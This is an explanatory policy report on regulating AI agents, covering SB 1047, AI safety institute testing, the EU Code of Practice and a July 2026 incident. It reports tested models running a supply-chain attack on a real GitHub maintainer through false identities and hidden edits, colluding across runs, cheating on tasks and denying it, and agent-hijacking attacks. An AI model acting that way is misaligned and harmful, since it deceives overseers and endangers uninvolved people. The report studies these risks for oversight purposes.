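Training and evaluation had to be exempt from the assessment, because a developer cannot assess a model without running it. But a model may first receive tools during these stages, sometimes with its safeguards turned off. The developer still had to have the shutdown capability and protocol in place and take reasonable care to prevent the model from posing unreasonable risks, and the incident clause had no exception for tests.

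The bill did not define "reasonable evaluation". Testing a model's hacking skills on an isolated network would surely have qualified. If the testers left a route to the internet open, the Attorney General could have argued that the evaluation was unreasonable and that the developer should have completed the assessment first. Courts never had to decide this question, which began to matter in practice after the agent attack of July 2026.

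One amendment weakened the bill's protection against the escape of model weights. The April version required cybersecurity measures against the "escape of the model weights from the developer's custody", whereas the corresponding duty in the final version concerned unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. Developers would still have had to report an escape to the state, but their duty to prevent one would have come from the general requirement of reasonable care.

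### How the clauses on autonomy changed

The February bill already contained the shutdown and protocol duties, according to *California's Focus on AI Development*, a summary by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. The wording on autonomy changed considerably. The California Legislature's comparison of the bill's versions, *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), lists ten sets of amendments between 20 March and 22 August.

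| Version | Harm from a model's own conduct | Autonomous behaviour that developers must report |
|---|---|---|
| Before 16 April | At least $500 million of damage by a model that autonomously does something criminal for a human | A "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior" that no user requested |
| 16 April | The same | The behaviour must materially increase the risk that someone or something uses a hazardous capability |
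| June | Mass casualties added; the conduct must amount to a serious or violent felony | Any behaviour that no user requested, if the incident demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm |
| Late August | The model acts with limited human oversight; the crime must require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | The same, extended to derivatives |

The early incident clause required a sustained sequence of acts, so it would have missed a single damaging one, such as a command that shut down a hospital's network. By June the clause no longer had this requirement. It was also extended to derivatives, which included models with tools attached.

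The June definition of harm improved on the earlier one by counting mass casualties even if the property damage was small. But its reliance on California's lists of serious and violent felonies weakened it. Those lists consist mainly of offences such as murder, robbery and arson, so an agent that caused enormous losses by breaking into computers might have fallen outside the clause. The August wording removed this restriction. It also replaced "autonomously", which is hard to measure, with "limited human oversight", which a court could examine by asking who had watched the model and who could have intervened. SB 53 later used the stricter phrase "no meaningful human oversight", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*.

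In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also narrowed an exemption. Earlier versions of the bill covered only harm that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The committee pointed out that this might exempt a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. The exemption made sense for a chat assistant that repeats information from a library book, and the committee limited it to publicly accessible information.

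In April the bill forbade a developer to begin training a model if there was an unreasonable risk that an individual, "or the covered model itself", might use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. The matching ban on release mentioned only an individual. The final text dropped the ban on starting training, but its ban on use and release covered harm that the model caused as well as harm that it enabled.

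### The argument over autonomous behaviour

Supporters were already citing agents as a reason for the bill in spring 2024. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit whose political arm co-sponsored it, wrote to legislators about new demonstrations of agents that could write code and take "hundreds of independent actions without human oversight". The letter appears in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for its 2 April hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It also quoted METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, which said developers now had to check whether systems stronger than GPT-4 could copy themselves autonomously or cause catastrophic harm. METR thought it was "no longer obvious that they won't be able to".

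Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that SB 1047 would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". It said these scenarios had "no basis in reality", and that developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm that their models, or people using them, might cause.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee answered the claim that only novelists worried about an AI catastrophe by saying that the industry's own leaders disagreed. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, supported the bill. This was a good reply to that claim but weaker evidence about agents, because the statement did not explain how a catastrophe might happen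 and the signatures did not show what AI models could do.

Wiener made a more cautious argument. He accepted that existing models lacked the hazardous capabilities, but said that safety tests showed "warning signs" and that nobody could rule out such capabilities in the next generation without testing it. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the supporters' website, likewise said that models trained in the next couple of years might acquire them. On this view, the harm was hypothetical in 2024, and the duty to test was a way to find out whether it would stay hypothetical. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has since refuted the claim that autonomous misconduct had no basis in reality, though it does not settle whether such misconduct could cause damage on the scale of $500 million.

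A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce also objected that the compute threshold would be obsolete within a year and that small models could be more dangerous than large ones. Open-source developers feared that they would have to build an off switch into models that anyone could download. In response, the Assembly committee limited the shutdown duty. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

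### The veto message

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He did not repeat the charge of science fiction, and to those who saw no problem to solve, he replied, "I disagree." He also accepted that California might have to act without Congress.

Newsom argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. He wanted rules based on evidence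 about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

Newsom vetoed the bill because of its scope. He did not mention agents or autonomous behaviour, and he did not object to the shutdown, audit or incident clauses.

The point about smaller models was valid but limited. SB 1047 would not have covered a small model that had learned from a much larger one if the small model cost less than $100 million to train. Earlier versions of the bill partly addressed this by also covering models expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. The industry coalition objected that nobody could tell what this meant in practice, the Senate committee agreed that it was unclear, and the clause was gone by June.

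Many supporters did not believe that the bill's focus on large models was Newsom's real reason for the veto. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, noted that the governor had warned weeks earlier about a "chilling effect" on the industry, and thought he would have been even less likely to sign a broader bill. That is plausible, but nobody outside the governor's office can confirm it. The danger from small models is a reason to regulate them too, but it does little to justify leaving large models unregulated.

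### Would a test based on deployment have caught agents?

How much damage an agent can do depends largely on what its owner connects it to, which favours Newsom's approach of regulating AI in high-risk environments. Suppose a water company lets an agent control its pumps, and the agent runs on a model that cost $5 million to train. SB 1047 would not have covered the model, and it placed no duties on the company. A rule for high-risk environments could have required the company to restrict the agent's permissions, log its actions and have an engineer approve any change in pressure. Such a rule would also have covered harm far below $500 million and products that already existed in 2024.

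But an agent can cause harm outside the setting where it works. The web shop with the double charges would not ordinarily count as a high-risk environment, yet its coding agent has a command line and perhaps an internet connection, through which it could reach the water company's computers. An inspector who looked only at the shop would see routine software maintenance. The EU's list of high-risk uses also misses this risk because it leaves out coding agents.

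A test based on where a model is deployed would miss the months in which a developer trains it to use tools and tries it out, because the model has not been deployed yet. SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability before training started, and its safeguards were meant to apply in every product built on the model.

Mowshowitz makes a similar case against regulating by use. People can quickly turn a general model to almost any purpose, he argues, and once a developer has published the weights, nobody can enforce limits on what others do with them. He adds that a legal limit on use could not restrain a future autonomous model more capable than its overseers. He concludes that use-based rules do "essentially nothing" about the most extreme risks. This is an overstatement, because restricting access to the pumps reduces the damage any agent can do there, whichever model it runs on. His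 argument is much stronger against rules that depend on an agent's stated purpose than against rules that restrict its access.

Legislators could have defined high-risk settings by access, to include any agent able to run code on an internet-connected machine. That definition would have covered the web shop's agent, but it would also have imposed duties on thousands of small companies, which is hard to reconcile with Newsom's complaint about burdens on basic functions.

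SB 1047's test was better than one based on setting for preventing the catastrophes the bill addressed when agents were built on the largest models, because it applied before release and regardless of where the agent worked. A test based on setting would have been better for smaller models and more common kinds of damage. The EU AI Act combines both approaches, and California could have done the same by adding rules for companies that deploy agents.

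Instead of signing the bill, Newsom sought advice from a group of experts that included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom Fortune (2024) described as a vocal opponent of the bill. Wiener said that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" and that voluntary commitments were unenforceable. He introduced SB 53 the following year. In the meantime, the government could test the most capable American models only as far as their developers agreed.

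## Testing agreements between AI companies and government institutes

On 29 August 2024, the day after the California Assembly passed SB 1047, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would let it test their new models. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), belonged to the government's science and technology department. Neither institute could regulate companies, but by December they had jointly tested two new models as agents, giving them a command line and other tools, a kind of test that no law then required developers to run.

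### What the companies agreed to

Each company signed a memorandum of understanding with the US institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would also jointly study how to evaluate capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The US institute planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

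NIST announced these terms in a summary that leaves out most practical details, including how long testers would have a model before release, which models counted as major, and whether testers could switch off a model's safeguards. These details matter a great deal for agents. Testers can put a list of questions to a chat assistant in an afternoon, but to test an agent they have to build an environment for it to act in, then repair it and start again when faults in the set-up make the agent fail.

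The agreements were voluntary, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. NIST announced no power to delay or block a release, so a company could launch a model regardless of what the testers found. SB 1047 would have let the state go to court to stop a dangerous release. But the agreements took effect immediately, and they weren't limited to damage above $500 million.

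The UK AI Safety Institute had already tested the first version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and it shared the results with the US institute. The UK institute listed autonomous capabilities among the subjects of its tests, along with the misuse of models for cyber, chemical and biological attacks.

The British government then signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. All three provided for cooperation with its institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI continued to work with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. All these arrangements still depended on the companies' consent, although the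 EU's 2025 Code of Practice had by then committed its signatories to outside evaluation in some cases.

Over time, UK AISI gained much deeper access to models than ordinary customers have. Anthropic gave it a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, which the institute tested for signs of misbehaviour. By 2026 it could also run some companies' models without the filters that normally block help with cyberattacks.

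### How the institutes built their agents

The first joint test covered the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024 together with its computer-use feature. The second covered OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which came out on 5 December. The institutes gave each developer their findings before the release and published them four weeks after the release for Claude and 13 days after for o1. OpenAI mentioned the tests in its *o1 system card* (2024), the safety document it published with the model, but left out the results.

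In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe an agent built on the loop of function calls that developers already used. The model wrote reasoning before each action, and the testers' software ran the action in a sandbox, a virtual computer separated from other systems. The loop continued until the agent finished the task or ran out of time.

The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and commands for creating and editing files. For cybersecurity tasks, the agents also had Ghidra, a program for working out what compiled software does. These were all text tools, so the agents could not look at a screen and move a cursor, and the test did not cover the main new feature Anthropic was about to sell.

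The cybersecurity tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, a hacking competition format in which the player has to find a short string of characters, the flag, hidden on a target computer. The British testers' prompts typically contained only the flag's location and a request to find it. For some tasks that the agent failed, a tester then added hints or corrected individual steps to see how much human help it needed.

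The institutes scored most cyber tasks by "Pass@10", the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in ten attempts. For a single task with the same chance of success p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^10

An agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of passing if it gets ten attempts and needs only one success. This measure is useful for assessing attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until something works, but it overstates the reliability of an agent that has to get a customer's payment system right the first time.

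| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Cyber tasks for technical non-experts (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks for apprentices (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
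| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Two accounts of the same test give different figures for o1 on apprentice tasks. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%, while NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives 36%. An apprentice here means someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity.

Many of the score differences are too small to mean much. The upgraded Claude attempted only 14 apprentice tasks, so its lead of 36% to 29% over the older version amounts to one extra task. In the November report, it scored 57% at improving machine-learning models. NIST lists the same Claude among the models compared with o1 in the December report, but the best of those models scored 49%. If the December test did include Claude, its score fell by at least eight points in a month, more likely because the set-up changed than because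 the model did.

The biology results show most clearly what tools can add. US AISI gave Claude multiple-choice questions from practical research. It tested two types of question first with a Python interpreter and scientific software, then without them. With these tools, Claude did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but the tools had no clear effect on questions about cloning. Testing Claude only as a chat assistant would have underestimated its ability on the sequence questions. UK AISI did not publish its biology results.

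### Capability and conduct

The institutes wrote that nobody should read their results as an indication that a model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had tested for a limited period, in a few domains, and had spent much less than it would cost to hire a person for the same work. They expected users to discover better techniques later.

The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied for testing often made mistakes when it called tools or formatted its answers. The institutes changed their prompts and added ways for the agent to recover from errors, but they warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher. The early version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. The model released in December was therefore somewhat different from the one the institutes had tested.

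At least one news report blurred the institutes' distinction between measuring a model and approving it. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku* (2024) reported that Anthropic had worked with the institutes to ensure that the model met the company's own safety standard. The institutes had not claimed this, and their tests had found weaknesses in the model's safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported that publicly known jailbreaks (inputs written to make a model answer forbidden requests) defeated the safeguards in most cases. Anthropic had already released the model when the evaluation was published, as it was entitled to do.

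These tests were more advanced than the laws of the time required. The AI Act required state-of-the-art evaluation but did not mention tools, and its duties for models did not yet apply. The institutes already normally let models use tools when testing their hacking and programming skills.

The tests measured whether an agent could find the flag or speed up a program when told to, but not what it would do if the permitted route failed and a forbidden one was open. A capture-the-flag score records whether the agent submitted the right string, not whether it read files it had no reason to open along the way. In a sandbox without bystanders, the agent also has nobody to harm. UK AISI had listed social engineering, which means manipulating people to gain access to a system, as one of nine relevant cyber skills, but did not assess it in either test.

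UK AISI later called establishing how a model will behave "a significantly harder scientific problem" than establishing what it can do. A tester only has to see a model break into a computer once to know that it can. To establish that it won't do so without being asked, the tester would have to cover all the situations in which it might.

### Hijacking and the security of agent products

In January 2025 the US institute published a study of agent hijacking, its term for attacks such as hiding instructions in a CV to mislead the haulage company's office agent.

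The institute tested an agent running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a collection of simulated work environments that researchers had built for such tests. The agent received an ordinary task from its user, but the material it had to read contained an instruction to do something harmful. The attack succeeded if the agent followed that instruction. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. After specialists from UK AISI worked on new attacks aimed at this model, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

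The score depended on the attackers' effort as much as on the model. A developer that ran only the known attacks could have truthfully reported that its agent resisted almost nine out of ten of them, and customers would have learned little about their real exposure.

The institute also repeated its attacks, since an outsider can send more than one email. The average success rate across a set of harmful tasks rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every attempt on every task had a 57% chance of success, attacks would have succeeded on almost all the tasks by the 25th attempt, so the agent must have resisted some tasks nearly always and others hardly at all. An attack can therefore be almost certain to work on a particular task, perhaps the most damaging one, even when the average success rate is much lower.

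Governments elsewhere were trying to agree on methods. In July 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, including Singapore, Japan and the UK, published their first joint exercise on agents. Singapore's institute led the tests on leaks of sensitive information and on fraud, and the UK's led those on cybersecurity. The institutes were more interested in how to run such tests than in ranking models. One difficulty was that testers have to read all of an agent's steps, because an agent may reach a harmless result by a dangerous route or fail at a harmful task only because it is incompetent.

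OpenAI had given CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, and that summer CAISI tested the version that customers were using. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws. A skilled attacker could have combined them with agent hijacking to take control of the computer the agent was using during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The demonstrated attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving CAISI's report.

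OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were harmless because other protections would block an attack. The attack worked only when CAISI combined these ordinary software flaws with the model's tendency to follow planted instructions. A test of the model alone or a conventional security review would probably have missed it. The AI Act has the same difficulty because it regulates models and systems separately. The episode is also a good argument for voluntary testing, since OpenAI shared the necessary information and acted on the result at once. But customers were already using the product when CAISI found the problem, and only OpenAI could decide whether and when to tell them.

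In February 2026 CAISI started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It supports industry-written standards, open protocols for connecting agents with other software, and research into agent security and identity. Identity covers how a website can tell that a visitor is an agent, whom the agent acts for and what it is permitted to do. The resulting standards are voluntary, so the initiative can help agents that follow the rules identify themselves, but it offers less help against an agent that opens an account under a false name.

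### The UK institute's test of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, an agent that UK AISI was testing opened several such accounts. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent looks for a protected piece of data, and had tested seven models on them across 122 runs. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted outside the scope of the test in ten of those runs and targeted real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two, in a single run, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

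In the most serious run, Mythos 5 could not find a way into the simulated network. It picked a real open-source project on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, and tried to add malicious code to it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target uses. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code.

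In another case, an agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found its instructions and reused accounts it had left behind, although the testers had intended the runs to be separate experiments.

The maintainer refused the code. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, though it acknowledged that some actions had limited effects in the real world. On 28 July, its general security monitoring detected traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour. It had not been monitoring the agents' actions in real time, so the first actions may have gone unnoticed for up to three days.

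UK AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access so that it could download tools, and had switched off the filters against cyber misuse. The agent had not broken out of its sandbox. Open internet access had been standard in the institute's cyber tests. The institute explained that it had accepted the risk with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. In July, Anthropic had reported incidents in its own outside testing in which models reached real systems, but in those cases the internet connection was a mistake (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

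The instructions were also poor. In some runs, an error in the prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the agent's limits, and nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone. This explains part of what happened, but agents in other runs did the same even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. The institute had assumed that a model with safety training would not need to be told to leave outsiders alone, but there was already reason to doubt this. On 22 July, Constantin (2026) had reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in another of the institute's studies cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

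### What the October investigations found

UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. Anthropic called the behaviour of its model, Mythos 5, "a severe form of dishonesty". The main open question was whether the model had believed that the maintainer was part of the exercise, since it had called the people it was targeting "personas" in its notes.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for UK AISI, replayed the incident from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. Another AI model simulated the responses to the agent's commands, so nothing reached the internet. On long tasks, an agent works partly from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers rewrote this summary in neutral terms, then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with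 the test.

With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays. When the researchers asked it a direct question at the same point, it usually answered correctly that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With about four additions, this was already the more common answer. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the agent not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

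The model often defended its conduct with bad arguments. It treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was software, although many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that the maintainer must be fictional because no responsible tester would send an agent after a stranger, but this assumes that the testers had intended the attack. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers identified supported continuing. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training which rewards finished tasks may have produced it, but they don't have enough information about Anthropic's training to check.

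These findings make it less likely that a well-meaning model made an honest mistake about its surroundings, which is the most reassuring explanation. They are also evidence against testing an agent by interviewing it, because Mythos 5 would usually have given a good answer if asked whether it was right to attack an uninvolved programmer.

Järviniemi and colleagues next tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios, each beginning after earlier attempts at a cyber challenge had failed. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. No other model did so in more than 8%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. The researchers designed the scenarios to recreate conditions that could lead a model to do this, so the 60% isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

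A score of zero also does not prove restraint. When GPT-5.5 gave up on an attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might have continued. Newer Claude models more often objected that the attack was harmful or out of scope, which is more encouraging, but they also suspected much more often that they were in a test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers could not tell whether the later models had improved or become better at recognising the test.

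### Testing agents with live internet access

In its August report, the institute acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled the incident. Anthropic said in a statement that the incident showed the need for a broader discussion of how to evaluate increasingly capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The most informative test environment is also the most dangerous. A live connection shows what an agent does when it can reach real people, but those people have not agreed to take part.

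The October replays produced the same kind of attack in a simulation, more often than in the original test and with no risk to anyone, which suggests that a simulation is often enough. Relying on simulations may become harder, however. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that the results of its commands were fabricated. If a model treats everything as a simulation, its good or bad behaviour there is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously in such cases, because Mythos 5 had also written that its targets were simulated when they were real.

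UK AISI has since stopped giving agents open internet access by default. Testers must now justify any connection, and the institute is building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action during a test. The controls will have to distinguish between different uses of the same website. An agent may need GitHub to download a tool, but in July an agent used GitHub to open false accounts and submit malicious code. A simple list of permitted sites would therefore not have prevented the attack.

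After the incident, UK AISI also had to agree new terms with Anthropic. These let a small number of researchers at the two organisations read the complete records, while a larger group saw versions without sensitive details. The institute informed GitHub and the people affected, and it is sharing the records with METR for an independent review. The published terms of the 2024 agreements had covered access to models and feedback to their developers, but not harm that a model might do to outsiders while a government was testing it.

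## The EU Code of Practice of 2025

On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety and security chapter expands the AI Act's four duties for top-tier models into 40 pages of commitments, including a commitment to test each model with the tools it is likely to have when deployed. The American and British AI safety institutes had been running such tests since 2024, but only with developers' permission.

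The Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider that signs the Code can follow it to show that it complies with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must prove compliance another way. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, even for a signatory. Besides fines, the Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 include demanding information, obtaining access to a model and recalling it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

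### Authors and signatories

Work on the code began in October 2024 under independent experts appointed by the Commission. The AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake chaired the work on the safety and security chapter. More than a thousand people and organisations from industry, universities and civil society took part. The drafters missed the Act's deadline of early May 2025 by two months.

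*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), from November, envisaged a more detailed text than the final one, with measures, sub-measures and key performance indicators that would show whether a company had done what it promised. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, dropped the indicators and contained 16 commitments for providers of top-tier models. The final version of the chapter has ten. It sets out in detail the questions a provider must answer, but often leaves open what counts as a good enough answer.

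By August 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as having signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI aren't on the list either. The Code therefore binds the companies behind the best-known commercial agents, but not the makers of several strong models that anyone can download and turn into an agent.

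### Loss of control in the first draft and the final text

The drafters treated loss of control as a systemic risk from the beginning, but they changed what the term meant.

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Nobody is able to control "powerful autonomous" models | People can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model |
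| Causes | None in the definition | Examples include misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to changed goals |
| AI that automates AI research | A separate systemic risk | One possible cause of loss of control, and a capability to consider |
| AI agents | An "autonomous AI agent" is one of the actors that can drive a risk | The phrase "AI agents" appears once, in an example of a safety measure |
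| Testing with tools | In a typical system, and in one that reveals the model's greatest potential for systemic risk | With tools that match the expected use, and methods that minimise the risk of underestimating the model |

The final definition, from July, is more useful to a tester because it describes three things that people must be able to do, and a tester can check each one. For example, a tester can change an agent's instructions halfway through a task, try to retrain it out of a habit, or order it to stop. The November wording left room for argument about whether a model was powerful and autonomous enough to count.

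The treatment of agents became somewhat weaker in other respects. Oliver and colleagues had written that models used in agentic systems might need their own set of measures and indicators, but the final text contains no such set. Signatories apply the same commitments to a model that answers recipe questions and one that administers servers overnight, and have to work out for themselves what those commitments mean in each case.

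The November draft would have required providers to consider automated AI research as a danger in itself, because it could greatly speed up AI development. The final text still requires them to consider whether a model could help build its successors, but mainly because this could lead to people losing control. A company that kept reliable control of agents doing most of its research could therefore conclude that the risk was acceptable, however fast its models improved.

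### From a list of risks to a decision

The final chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a cycle in which a provider identifies risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, the provider adds safeguards and starts again. The provider describes its general method in a document called a framework, and the results for each model in a report to the AI Office.

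Risk identification starts with four risks, listed in Appendix 1.4, that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents or threats to infrastructure. The entry on cyber offence covers models that enable large attacks, especially by making them easier for malicious people to carry out. An agent that attacks a computer when nobody wanted it to fits more naturally under loss of control, but a careful provider would assess it under both.

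The provider then examines the possible sources of each risk, which Appendix 1.3 divides into capabilities, propensities, and affordances and other circumstances. Suppose a coding agent could finish its task faster with a colleague's password. The ability to find and use the password is a capability, a tendency to do so without permission is a propensity, and a password left in a file the agent can read is an affordance.

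- The 14 capabilities include operating autonomously, long-horizon planning, evading human oversight, self-replication, automating AI research and using tools, including "computer use".
- The ten propensities include misalignment with human intent, harmful resistance to changed goals, colluding with other AI models, and "lawlessness".
- The 13 affordances and other sources include access to tools, computing power or critical infrastructure, the level of human oversight, and interactions with other AI models.

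The Code defines lawlessness as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, or for the legally protected interests of those affected. SB 1047 also compared models with people, but only to define critical harm. The Code uses the comparison to describe a tendency that providers can test for before any harm occurs.

The list of affordances makes the tools connected to a model part of the model's assessment. The Code's glossary supports this by treating versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model. If a laboratory can reasonably foresee that customers will connect its model to a command line, it can't leave the command line out of the assessment on the grounds that it belongs to someone else's product.

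A provider must consider the listed sources but doesn't have to test for each of them. The tests follow Appendix 3, which requires state-of-the-art "elicitation", meaning technical work to draw out the most a model can do. Providers can adjust the tools, the computing time and the scaffolding, the software that lets a model act in a loop. At a minimum, they must match what a capable wrongdoer could get out of the model, and test it with scaffolding or tool access equivalent to that in its expected use. They must also minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms because it has recognised the test.

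Evaluators need adequate time, staff and computing power and, where appropriate, access to versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also take part, unless the provider searches early and finds nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To use the second exemption, a provider must show, among other things, that the new model scores no higher on simple benchmarks and has no known difference in capabilities, tools or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

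A weakness of the exemption is that the earlier model may never have gone through the Code's own assessment. It can be one that was already on the market when the Code appeared, as long as the provider knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore compare a new agent model with one it had tested mainly as a chat assistant. But if the new model had more tools or worked for longer without supervision, the company would find it hard to argue that nothing relevant had changed.

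To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the provider sets measurable tiers, usually of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It adds a safety margin for errors in the tests, later improvements and safeguards that fail. Under Measure 4.2, the provider may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This resembles SB 1047's ban on using or releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but under the Code the provider sets the threshold, and the AI Office can challenge it.

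Safeguards must be "appropriate" and robust against people who try to defeat them. Measure 5.1 gives eight examples, including filtering training data, monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and releasing it in stages. The seventh concerns "safe ecosystems of AI agents" and mentions ways to identify models, specialised communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents. These techniques are only examples, so a provider can comply without using any of them if its other safeguards are adequate. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* nevertheless describes them as a requirement.

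After release, the provider must gather information on what the model does, for example through user reports, bug bounties or records of its inputs and outputs. A provider that sells its own agent must monitor the model as part of that product. Providers must also give outside researchers free access for testing, including to any written reasoning the model produces, and may not retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules. They must track and report serious incidents. The Code doesn't require anyone to watch an agent while it works, and post-market monitoring might consist of statistics that an analyst reads a week later.

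### Models that a company hasn't released

Under the Code, a signatory's framework must take account of models it is developing or using as well as those it sells. The signatory must adopt the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets or will meet the top-tier threshold, which may happen during training. The glossary defines "use" to include the signatory's own use, so the rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks also covers a model that only the signatory's staff can access.

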